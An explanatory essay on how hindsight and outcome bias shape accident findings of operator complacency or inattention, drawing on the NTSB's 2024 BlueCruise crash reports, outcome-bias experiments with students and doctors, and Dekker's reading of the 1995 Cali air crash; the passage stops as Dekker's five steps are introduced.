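# Hindsight and outcome bias in accident reports that blame operator complacency or inattention

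## How accident reports assign cause, and where hindsight enters

When an automated system fails and the person supervising it does not step in, investigators often blame that person, concluding that the pilot was complacent, the driver was inattentive, or the watch officer relied too much on the machine. Such a finding can rest on evidence about what the person was doing. It can also rest largely on the accident itself, because investigators who know the outcome find it hard to judge how things looked beforehand. Psychologists distinguish two such errors, hindsight bias and outcome bias, and both matter when judging what anyone can fairly expect of a person who supervises a machine.

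The official finding on a 2024 crash in Texas is fairly typical. On the night of February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E doing about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system" and disengagement from driving.

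That sentence makes several claims that need different evidence. Only the claim that the driver did not respond follows from the crash itself, and the car's recorders were enough to show it. To show that he could have responded, the investigators needed sight lines, lighting, speed, and some idea of what an attentive driver manages at 75 mph in the dark. To show that he was distracted, they needed data on where he was looking, or his own account. The claim that overreliance caused the distraction is the hardest to support because it concerns why he looked away. Supporting it would take evidence of what he believed about the car or how he behaved when he drove it himself.

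### The parts of a report and the no-blame rule

The NTSB's report covers the San Antonio crash and a similar one in Philadelphia on March 3, 2024, in which another Mach-E under BlueCruise hit a stopped car at about 72 mph and two people died. The report has four parts. The factual part describes the road, vehicles, recorded data and drivers. In the analysis, the investigators interpret those facts, for instance by working out how many seconds the Honda was in view. The conclusions contain twenty numbered findings and a formal statement of probable cause for each crash, followed by contributing factors. Recommendations come last.

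Aviation uses the same layout. It comes from *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation rules that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sets for its member states. The analysis may draw only on information documented in the factual part, and only where it is relevant to the conclusions and causes. This is sensible, but it also means that the outcome influences which facts investigators record from the start. For example, they measured the line of sight to one particular spot on Interstate 10 because a Honda had been standing there.

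ICAO defines a cause as an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so investigators must judge what would have happened had something been different. Under both definitions, naming a cause or factor does not imply fault. ICAO's central rule is that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must keep the investigation separate from any court or disciplinary proceedings.

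The separation may not hold once a report is out, because final reports are public. ICAO recommends that states consider keeping the analysis and conclusions out of proceedings about blame, but this recommendation is weaker than the binding standards around it. The rules also cover only aircraft, though the wish to keep safety work and prosecution apart extends well beyond aviation. After a road crash, the two can run at the same time. When the NTSB's findings came out, Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver faced a pending charge of DUI homicide.

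A no-blame rule governs the purpose of a finding but does little about how investigators reach it. An investigator with no wish to blame anyone can still misjudge what a driver could have seen. The wording can also change within a report. In its numbered findings, the NTSB wrote that the San Antonio driver "did not respond" to the Honda, but in the probable cause it wrote of his "failure to respond". "Failure" implies that he fell short of a standard, which someone has to supply.

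### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse. Hindsight bias is judging an event as more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision as worse because it ended badly.

Suppose a driver using partial automation on an empty motorway at night looks down at the navigation screen for two seconds, as she has done on many nights without incident. This time a car is standing in her lane and she hits it. One investigator says she should have expected a stopped car there. He is showing hindsight bias, because he overestimates how likely it looked before the crash. A colleague disagrees, saying a stopped car was as unlikely as on all the other nights. Yet she calls the glance reckless, although she would have called it ordinary had the road been clear, which is outcome bias. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more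 foreseeable and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse, and a person can show either without the other. Psychologists test for them by giving people identical cases with different endings.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of research on error in complex systems, starts from the premise that process and outcome are only loosely coupled. Good decisions sometimes end in disaster, and careless ones usually do no harm. The cases that accident investigators see have already been selected by outcome. ICAO notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result", yet states must investigate every accident but are required to investigate serious incidents only when the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. Below that weight, investigating them is a recommendation. Two-second glances away that cause no harm mostly leave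 no report, so an investigator has few of them to compare with the one that killed somebody.

If a driver hits a stationary car without braking, the crash raises the probability that he was not looking. The size of the increase depends on the detectability of the hazard, meaning the chance that a competent person in the same situation would have noticed it in time. As an example with made-up numbers, say that 20% of drivers at any given moment are inattentive, and that an inattentive driver misses a stopped car 90% of the time. If attentive drivers miss it only 10% of the time, then of every 100 drivers about 18 are inattentive and miss it, and 8 are attentive and miss it. Someone who missed it was therefore inattentive with a probability of 18 in 26, or about 69%. If the car is harder to notice, so that attentive drivers miss it half the time, 40 attentive drivers miss it and the probability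 falls to 18 in 58, or about 31%, even though the behaviour and the crash are the same.

Because of hindsight bias, an investigator who knows where the stopped car was will tend to underestimate how often an attentive driver would have missed it. The more he underestimates this rate, the more inattentive the actual driver looks. An investigator who finds negligent monitoring is judging both that an attentive person would have caught the problem and that this person's checking fell below a reasonable standard. Knowing the outcome makes the problem look easy to catch, and outcome bias makes the checking look worse than it would have if nothing had gone wrong.

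The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand tells investigators that phrases such as "the pilot should have" or "the engineer could have" in a report show that the investigator has used hindsight to judge the person and has not explained why the action made sense at the time. These phrases are a useful warning sign but not conclusive, because "should have" can also summarise a measurement. For example, the NTSB wrote that conditions in San Antonio "should have provided" the driver with adequate opportunity to observe the Honda, and it supported this with a surveyed line of sight.

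### Complacency, inattention and overreliance

Findings about monitoring rely heavily on these three words. Each can describe what a person did or explain why they did it, and reports switch between the two uses.

The NTSB's preferred term is *overreliance*, which it defines in a footnote as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed. This definition describes behaviour, and the NTSB more or less keeps to it in the executive summary, where the San Antonio driver "exhibited" overreliance. But in the probable cause, his distraction *stems from* overreliance, which makes overreliance a cause. Under the footnote's definition, this would mean that he stopped monitoring because he was not monitoring. For the sentence to explain anything, overreliance has to mean something further, such as a belief that the car would deal with whatever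 came up.

The definition of *automation complacency* includes that belief. The term means too little checking of an automated system, attributed to unjustified trust in it. Using the term therefore involves two claims, one about checking, which a camera can partly record, and one about trust, which it cannot. The NTSB uses the word alongside *overreliance* in its analysis. It later recommends that regulators require driver monitoring systems (sensors that infer whether a driver is attending and give alerts when not) capable of minimising "automation complacency". These systems can act on where drivers look but cannot detect how much they trust the car, so here complacency must mean the behaviour of checking too little.

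*Inattention* looks like the most neutral of the three, and it describes behaviour when gaze data or a phone record supports it. Often, though, investigators infer it from the missed signal and then use it to explain why the person missed the signal, which is circular. The word also doesn't distinguish between looking straight at something without taking it in and attending closely to the wrong thing.

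The cause a report assigns affects what is done next. If a driver looked away because he trusted the car too much, one might correct that trust. If he looked away because he needed to read directions to a charging station on a screen, better warnings about the limits of automation would probably not have helped.

### Three questions for any such finding

A reader can test a finding of complacency or inattention by asking:

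1. What was there to notice, and how likely was a competent person in that position to notice it in time?
2. What evidence, other than the outcome, shows that the person was not attending?
3. What did the investigators find beyond the operator, and how much of it reached the statement of cause?

The San Antonio report has reasonably strong evidence that there was something for the driver to notice. The NTSB calculated a clear line of sight of 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, on a lit road, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The investigators acknowledged that nobody expects a stopped car in sparse traffic at 9:48 p.m., and they cited a laboratory study in which people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. But they also noted that another motorist, who came upon the Honda shortly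 before the Ford did, changed lanes in time. Her lane change is good evidence that the Honda was avoidable, but she described the encounter as sudden and narrowly missed the car, which suggests that even a driver who was looking had less margin than 12 seconds implies.

The Philadelphia report is weaker on this point. The line of sight was about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, and a third car had just swerved out of the lane, which shortened the view by an unknown amount. The module that tracked the vehicle ahead kept only the last 2 seconds of data, so the NTSB could not determine when that car moved over. It still found that the driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard, citing the stopped car's rear lights, the reduced speed limit and the swerve as cues.

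The San Antonio crash has much more independent evidence of inattention than most accidents do. The driver monitoring system gave alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road for about 1 second in total, and his final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. He told police and Ford that he had been looking at the console for directions to a charging station. The NTSB also listed his failure to perceive the Honda earlier and the complete absence of avoidance manoeuvres as signs of disengagement. Both are part of the outcome, so they aren't independent evidence, but the finding of distraction stands without them.

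The evidence for overreliance is weaker. The NTSB linked the driver's disengagement to trust in the automation by citing his short glances, the earlier alerts and evidence that he understood BlueCruise, since he had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. But a man looking for a charging station might look at the screen just as often in a car with no automation. General research is consistent with the NTSB's explanation. In one survey the NTSB cites, owners of cars with partial automation said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on. That makes overreliance plausible in this case. Comparing the driver's glances with the system on and off would have tested it, but the investigators had only 5 seconds of gaze data.

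The NTSB found many problems beyond the operator's conduct. A brief glance at the road was enough to reset the monitoring system's distraction timer, so a driver could look mostly at the console and hear few warnings. No federal guidelines existed for building partial automation safely. The probable cause for San Antonio lists the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, but it omits the timer and the lack of guidelines. The recommendations give a rather different picture of the accident. All six new ones are addressed to the US Department of Transportation, the federal road-safety regulator or Ford, and none to drivers.

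Investigators who look beyond the operator can still be biased by hindsight. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable in which enlightened people shift the blame for an explosion from the man who entered the wrong number to the managers and designers behind him. The managers protest that they did not know what the consequences would be, and someone in the crowd reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight. Ford's engineers likewise chose the rule for that timer without knowing what would happen in San Antonio. Investigators need separate evidence that the choice was poor at the time, just as they need such evidence to fault the driver.

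## Experiments that change only the outcome

Nobody can check how the NTSB would have judged the San Antonio driver if the Honda had pulled away in time. Experimenters can run that kind of check by writing a case and randomly assigning readers to different endings, or to no ending. If the groups then disagree about how foreseeable the ending was, or how well somebody behaved, the ending is the likely reason.

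### Foreseeability

The classic experiment on foreseeability dates from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account came with four possible results, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the probability of each result. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the results as the real one. The sentence was false for three of those four groups.

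Fischhoff ran this experiment six times with four different events, giving 24 comparisons between people who believed a particular ending had happened and people who had been given no ending. In all 24, the believers gave that ending a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The less likely an ending had looked beforehand, the more a report of it multiplied its judged odds. This is a problem for accident investigators because accidents nearly always look unlikely beforehand.

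The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who were not told an ending rated that sentence's relevance at 4.3, while students who believed the British had won rated it at 5.8. An investigator deciding which facts of a night on Interstate 10 were cues is making the same sort of judgment.

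In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and the mean rise was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. In another, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the rise was 8.7 points. Investigators do roughly the same thing as this second group when they ask what a driver could have expected, except that they usually have less in common with the driver than one student has with another.

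Attempts to repeat this work have given mixed results. FORRT, an open-science group, lists one success and two failures on the page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in its atlas of replications. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not, and the effect was only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure on FORRT's list has a summary worded almost identically to theirs, so the two may share a dataset.

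The evidence for hindsight bias goes beyond this one experiment. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016), a review for people who train doctors with simulated emergencies, cites a count of over 800 articles on the bias and notes that it appears across age groups and cultures. Its size is less certain. As Seda and colleagues point out, the endings in Fischhoff's stories are also emotionally neutral. A fatal crash is emotionally charged, so neither the 10.8 points nor the null result directly shows how much the bias would distort an accident report.

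### Decision quality

Fischhoff measured how likely outcomes looked. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether the outcome affects how people rate a decision even when the probabilities are fixed and stated in the text. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

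Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher. An investigator's sincere claim to have ignored the outcome is therefore weak evidence that he did.

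Baron and Hershey also tested a gamble whose outcome could not hint at hidden information. In the physician's case, the students might reasonably have suspected that the physician knew something the text left out, and taken the death as a hint of what it was. In the gamble, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, a fair roulette wheel determines whether the gamble wins, and the students know that he has no more information than they do. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated people lower for declining a gamble that would have won.

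In another experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. A fellow student draws two cards for money, and red cards win. He draws the first from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck that is half red. If his first card was black, switching makes sense, because the black card suggests that less than half of the mystery deck is red. If it was red, staying would have been the better choice. Baron and Hershey then asked whether participants would let him choose for them again. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing and 1 less. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less, although switching was the better decision in that case.

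Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one ending, which is closer to real life than the original design, where the same student rated both. The gap in ratings was larger than in the original. When the physician had decided to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap may have been larger because nobody could remember rating the other version, or because this scenario happens to produce a strong effect. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and they too rated the successes higher, 1.71 against 0.96.

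Most of the others said that it should count, whereas in 1988 seven students in eight said that it should not. Many people, then, think on reflection that it is right to mark down a decision because it ended in a death. When the operation had worked, participants also thought it more likely that most people would have gone ahead with it. The difference was small, 4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale, but investigators also rely on a judgment of what others would have done when they compare an operator with a competent person in the same position.

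### Doctors judging doctors

Students rating strangers in invented cases are not a close match for professionals reviewing their peers. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthetists to judge whether the care in a set of cases had been appropriate. The anaesthetists more often judged it inadequate when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary, according to a summary in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025).

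A larger and more recent study also included cases with no stated outcome, so it can show whether good outcomes raise ratings, bad outcomes lower them, or both. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent case descriptions to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. Each doctor rated four cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor, and a computer chose at random whether a case had a good outcome, a bad outcome or none stated. The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

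| Case, and quality of care by design | Rated adequate: bad / no / good ending | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: bad / no / good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | no significant difference | 8.0% / 6.6% / 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32.4% / 14.9% / 20.0% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% / 31% / 43% | 43.5% / 32.1% / 31.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62.2% / 49.2% / 38.2% |

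In the abdominal pain case, doctors who read that the patient's appendix had perforated were about half as likely to call the care adequate as doctors who were told no outcome, and a good outcome raised the share only slightly. In the chest pain case, few of the doctors who were told no outcome called the care adequate, so a bad outcome could not lower the share much, but a good outcome tripled it. People who supervise machines carelessly are probably judged more leniently in a similar way when no accident follows.

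In the headache case, doctors rated the care about equally well whatever happened to the patient, and an earlier American study with the same case had found no significant difference either. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is excellent. They also note that the bad outcome in this case was rare, and that the doctors recognised it as rare whichever ending they had read. One case cannot show whether the doctors stood by the care because there was nothing to criticise or because the bad ending did not make the harm look more predictable.

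If the quality of care is what matters, the bias should distort judgments most where the standard is vague or the conduct is middling, as is often the case in monitoring. A driver has a duty to watch the road, but that duty doesn't specify how long he may look at a map, so the outcome can easily influence a reviewer who has to settle the question after a fatal crash. A pilot who demonstrably made every required check at the required time might be in the same position as the headache doctor, though that is a guess from one vignette.

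Van Sassen and colleagues tested 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands, who had nearly 20 years of medical experience on average. In each of six cases, the symptoms fitted two diagnoses and the trainee treated one without testing for the other. For example, a trainee gives antibiotics to a breathless patient, assuming pneumonia, without considering a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers, and in the other the patient turns out to have a clot. The supervisors' grades averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the ending was good and 5.25 when it was bad. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so the bad endings lowered the average from a pass to a fail.

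The trainee made the same mistake in both versions, so the harsher score may have been the fair one, with the good ending making supervisors more lenient. The study can't settle this because no group read the cases without an ending. Supervisors made more criticisms after a bad ending, 2.35 per case against 1.80, but about 97% of all their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning and hardly any mentioned the outcome. Accident reports also discuss conduct far more than they moralise about the result, and this study suggests that they can do so and still be affected by outcome bias. In an earlier experiment that van Sassen and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed identical reasoning counted twice as many errors when the diagnosis had turned out to be wrong.

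A British study shows how the extra criticisms might arise. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, had groups of doctors discuss a real case from an official homicide inquiry. Halfway through, the researchers told each group that it had ended in a homicide, a suicide or no incident. The doctors did not change their preferred treatment plans, but those who heard of a homicide began citing passages about danger to others that they had earlier passed over. The results are preliminary and come from only ten doctors, but they agree with what Fischhoff's students did with the British officers.

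### Negligence

A finding that someone failed to monitor properly resembles a negligence verdict, and experimenters have also tested how knowing the outcome affects such verdicts. In 1996 LaBine and LaBine gave people a case in which a therapist treats a potentially dangerous patient. Some read that the patient became violent, some that he did not, and some read no ending. Those who read that he became violent judged the violence more foreseeable and the therapist's conduct less reasonable, and were more likely to call the therapist negligent.

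Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants to imagine an administrative hearing and decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Most thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others imagined a trial after a flood, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The hearing and the trial also required slightly different judgments, but the reversal is hard to explain by the setting alone.

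### When the outcome is evidence

A sound objection to this argument is that outcomes are evidence. Careless people have more accidents, so a reviewer who thinks worse of an operator after an accident may be reasoning correctly. A calculation shows how much the accident should change the reviewer's judgment.

Suppose that 10% of operators are careless, and that over some period a careful operator has a 0.5% chance of an accident and a careless one a 2% chance. Among 10,000 operators, the 1,000 careless ones will have about 20 accidents and the 9,000 careful ones about 45. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who had an accident is careless is

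$$P(\text{careless}\mid\text{accident})=\frac{0.10\times 0.02}{0.10\times 0.02+0.90\times 0.005}\approx 0.31$$

The accident raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to 31%, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But more than two-thirds of the operators who had accidents were careful. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9, and the accident multiplies them by 4 because careless operators have four times the risk. To be 90% sure from the accident alone, he would need a multiplier of 81. An accident-free period lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.9%.

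The result depends heavily on how often careful people have the accident, as it did with the stopped car that attentive drivers might also miss, and investigators rarely know that figure. If hindsight leads an investigator to put the risk at 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the same calculation gives 82%.

Baron and Hershey argued that a judge may properly use an outcome when the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks, because the outcome is then a clue to that information. The outcome is especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to hide what he knew. Once the judge has everything the decision-maker had, the outcome adds nothing to an assessment of the decision. By the same reasoning, an investigator should give a crash less weight as the record grows. If he knows only that a driver hit a stopped car, he can fairly suspect that the driver was looking elsewhere, but once he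 has camera data showing where the driver was looking in the last 5 seconds, the crash adds no further evidence on that point.

An outcome can also teach people how common a hazard is. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkas. If the judge hears of another Gurka victory, he may reasonably raise his estimate above 50%, which is useful for predicting the next war. In the same way, a regulator may conclude from a series of crashes that cars stop in live traffic lanes more often than anyone had thought, and change the rules, but the driver in the first crash did not have that information.

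Legitimate inference cannot explain the results with the roulette wheel or the card decks, because the participants had all the information there was. It may explain some of the results in the medical studies. Baron and Hershey criticised an earlier experiment in which nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed rail down, because the patient's fall might have told them something about how alert the patient was. The same criticism applies to some extent to the study of Dutch doctors, since someone who reads that an appendix perforated may infer that the patient looked sicker than the text conveyed. That could account for part of the drop from 84% to 44%, although the doctors had the details of the case and the care in front of them, so they would have had to infer a great deal from the outcome. The student experiments are therefore better evidence that the bias exists, while the study of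 doctors gives a better, though somewhat inflated, estimate of its size among professionals.

### Investigators and monitoring

None of these experiments used trained accident investigators, and none concerned a person watching an automated system. Motavalli and Nestel list accident investigation among the fields where researchers have studied hindsight bias, so something closer may exist. The experiments described here are about decisions that somebody made, such as whether to operate or which illness to treat. A lapse in monitoring is usually something a person did not do over a stretch of time, and he may never have made a decision. Reviewers may find it easier to see such a lapse as a fault once they know what happened during it, but this is a conjecture.

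Accident investigators have some protection from outcome bias that the doctors lacked. They work for months, often with recorded data, while Plaum and colleagues told their participants to allow 20 to 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire. With better evidence, investigators have fewer gaps to fill by reasoning back from the outcome. Experience alone probably doesn't help much, since years of practice made no difference to the Dutch doctors' ratings.

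Investigators often reconstruct events in animations or watch footage of them, which may make the bias worse. Motavalli and Nestel report that video of past events increases hindsight bias, perhaps because it shows each event leading smoothly to the next until the outcome. A fairly simple, direct test would be to give trained investigators the same hour of recorded monitoring, tell only half of them that it ended in a crash, and ask them all whether the monitoring was adequate.

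## Missed cues and "should have noticed" in the 1995 Cali crash

Without an experiment on investigators, we can look for hindsight in the reasoning of a finished report. Sidney Dekker, then a human factors researcher at Linköping in Sweden, did this in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002). He used several passages from the official report on the Cali crash, in which an airliner hit a mountain in Colombia, to show how investigators end up judging people from outside the situation.

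On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, whose airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains. The controller had no radar. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the Colombian aviation authority's account, he cleared the flight to Cali and asked the pilots to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon on the way. The captain set the flight management computer to go direct to Cali, and this removed every point in between, including Tulua, from its displays. A minute later the controller offered runway 19, a straight-in landing, and the pilots accepted.

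The approach chart showed a beacon called Rozo just before that runway and marked it "R". One of the pilots entered R in the computer, but the computer's database used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away. Rozo came up only if a pilot typed its full name. The aircraft turned left, towards Bogotá.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the timings. The aircraft passed Tulua at 21:37:43, and over the next 98 seconds it turned from a southerly heading to an easterly one. The first officer then turned right, back towards the runway's centre line, but a mountain ridge was now in the way. The ground warning sounded about two minutes later, and 12 or 13 seconds after that the aircraft hit trees near the summit. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

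### Dekker's three mechanisms

Dekker describes three habits that hindsight encourages in investigators. They combine scattered fragments of behaviour into one tidy story, treat what people could have done differently as an explanation, and judge people against rules and cues that the investigators looked up after the crash.

Dekker's example of regrouping is "hurry". Aeronautica Civil wrote that the captain wanted to hurry the arrival because the flight had left Miami late and the delay was cutting into the flight attendants' rest. It quoted the captain asking the first officer at 21:26:01 to "keep the speed up in the descent". It also quoted the first officer's reply when the captain suggested runway 19 at 21:36:38, that they would "have to scramble to get down". The two remarks came more than ten minutes apart, and Dekker objects that each had its own context. He argues that investigators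 who search a recording for haste will find it and then use it to explain the errors.

But Dekker also regrouped the evidence. He supplied the words "This is" to join the remark about speed to "evidence of the hurried nature of the tasks performed". In the original, the latter phrase follows a list of eight tasks that the runway change created. It describes how the pilots worked in the 65 seconds between accepting the runway and passing Tulua, during which the captain asked whether they had time to pull out the approach chart. This is good evidence that the pilots were short of time, but the evidence that they took the runway because they were worried about the delay is much weaker. Aeronautica Civil thought it likely that both pilots had accepted similar offers before and landed without incident, but it still listed their "ongoing efforts to expedite their approach and landing" first among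 the contributing factors.

The Cali report also contains many counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened had someone acted differently. Aeronautica Civil wrote that the pilots might have avoided the accident had they studied the charts earlier, and it listed their failure to discontinue the approach despite "numerous cues" as a probable cause. Both claims may well be true, but neither explains why the pilots continued. Dekker argues that a series of missed opportunities is visible only to someone working backwards from the crash. To the pilots, continuing may not have felt like a decision.

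Aeronautica Civil gave a good explanation for why the captain kept trying to find the Tulua beacon. American's pilots learned that the flight computer either worked or failed outright, and pilots who were confused by it usually sorted things out by pressing more keys. So the captain probably thought he was making an input error. Aeronautica Civil wrote that he "could not be expected to recognize" that the beacon was already behind him, yet it listed the crew's lack of awareness of "the relative location of critical radio aids" among the probable causes. The contributing factors mention the software that dropped Tulua, but the conclusions don't explain why the captain's persistence made sense.

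Dekker cites, as an example of judging people by rules, the finding that one pilot executed the turn to Romeo without verifying the entry or getting the other pilot's approval, as American Airlines' procedures required. He argues that investigators can nearly always find a rule that people did not follow, and that such departures are also common on flights that end well.

The passage on the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that pilots raise to descend faster, is a clearer case of the same habit. The pilots left them up while trying to climb over the ridge. Aeronautica Civil acknowledged that few cues showed they were up and that American had no procedure for lowering them in such an escape. It then wrote that the pilots "should have recognized" that they were up, because speedbrakes have a critical effect on the climb. That effect made noticing important but no easier. The Civil Aviation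 Authority of New Zealand treats the phrase as a sign of hindsight, and no measurement supports it here.

### What the displays showed

Dekker quotes a list, which Boeing gave the investigators, of signs that the aircraft was turning left. If the pilots had selected the map display, it would have shown a curved path leading away from the intended course. The VOR display, which shows how far the aircraft is from a chosen radio course, would have had its needle off to the right. The attitude display would have shown about 16 degrees of bank, and the heading indicators would have been moving. The crew may also have had a pointer to the Rozo beacon.

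Dekker, following Woods and colleagues, distinguishes available data, which were physically present, from observable data, which the person could have noticed given their tasks, goals and expectations. Boeing's list concerns availability, and even that is partly uncertain. The flight recorder did not store which display formats the pilots had selected, as both Aeronautica Civil and the NTSB complained, so nobody knows whether either pilot had the map on his screen.

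The bank and heading were almost certainly visible, but it is harder to say whether the pilots could reasonably have noticed them. The aircraft was turning in the dark at slightly less than one degree per second, and one of the pilots had just entered a new course, so they would have expected a small turn. Both were busy with the chart and with working out where Tulua was.

The map would have been a much better cue. When investigators entered R in a simulator, a white dashed line ran off the map to the east-northeast before they confirmed the entry, although the runway lay to the south. The NTSB considered this line easier to use than comparing coordinates. A pilot who had the map displayed and looked at it then could hardly have mistaken the line for the route to Rozo.

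The pilots did eventually notice the turn. The first officer asked "where are we?" 66 seconds after it began, and half a minute later he was turning back. Neither pilot noticed the ridge until the warning sounded, and none of the displays on Boeing's list would have shown it. Terrain did not appear on the navigation displays. The approach chart marked the high points with dots and heights, which Aeronautica Civil admitted take time to interpret.

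### The argument from a missed cue

When someone says that an operator should have noticed, the full argument is usually something like this:

1. The cue was present.
2. A competent person in the same position would have seen it.
3. This person did not see it.
4. Therefore this person was negligent.

Recorders and equipment manuals can show that the cue was present. Voice recordings, gaze data or the person's own account can show that he missed it, though investigators often know only that he did nothing. The claim that a competent person would have noticed it tends to come from hindsight. Investigators seldom have data on what people who were not there would have noticed, so they imagine the scene themselves, already knowing which of a hundred readings mattered. Hindsight plays a smaller part in the claim that the cue was present, since investigators single out that reading as "the cue"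 only because of the crash.

Whether the Cali crew should have noticed the wrong beacon depends largely on how many competent crews would have caught it. Even if nearly all of them would have, the Cali crew wasn't necessarily negligent, because careful people miss things too.

One could estimate how many crews would have missed the same cues by putting other crews in a simulator with the same workload and not telling them what was being tested. The Cali investigators used simulators to reproduce the displays and the flight path, but they did not report a trial of this kind. In 1992 a Thai Airways Airbus had hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were working the flight computer, having lost track of beacons that were behind them. American used that accident in its training, and Aeronautica Civil faulted the Cali pilots for not seeing the parallel. But the parallel also suggests that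 trained pilots in this position are prone to the same error, which weakens the claim that a competent crew would have caught the problem. Kathmandu is a single case that came to light only because it ended in a crash, so it can't show how often crews make this error.

Aeronautica Civil wrote of failures and inadequate planning but did not call the pilots negligent. Other inquiries have gone further. Dekker mentions a military helicopter crash in Scotland in 1994 that killed 29 people, after which the official inquiry found the dead pilots guilty of gross negligence.

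The findings about monitoring at Cali have the same gap. The NTSB wrote that repeated exposure to hazardous places can create complacency, and that both pilots failed to take the extra precautions Cali needed. The captain had flown there 13 times, but the first officer had never been. Aeronautica Civil thought the first officer had relied on the captain's experience and relaxed his vigilance. It cited two questions he asked the captain, about altimeter settings and speed restrictions, but a vigilant newcomer might well ask both.

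Aeronautica Civil also wrote that nobody had monitored the flight path for over a minute just before the accident. In the last minute of the recording, the pilots discussed Tulua, agreed to head for Rozo, remarked that they were passing 10,000 feet and told the controller their altitude. They were paying attention to their course and height, but not to the ground ahead. *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, lists the crash under "Ineffective Monitoring" among other labels. That label doesn't distinguish what the pilots were monitoring from what they missed.

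### Dekker's five steps

Dekker's alternative is based on local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and resources at the time. He therefore asks investigators to find out why an action made sense, and proposes five steps for doing so.

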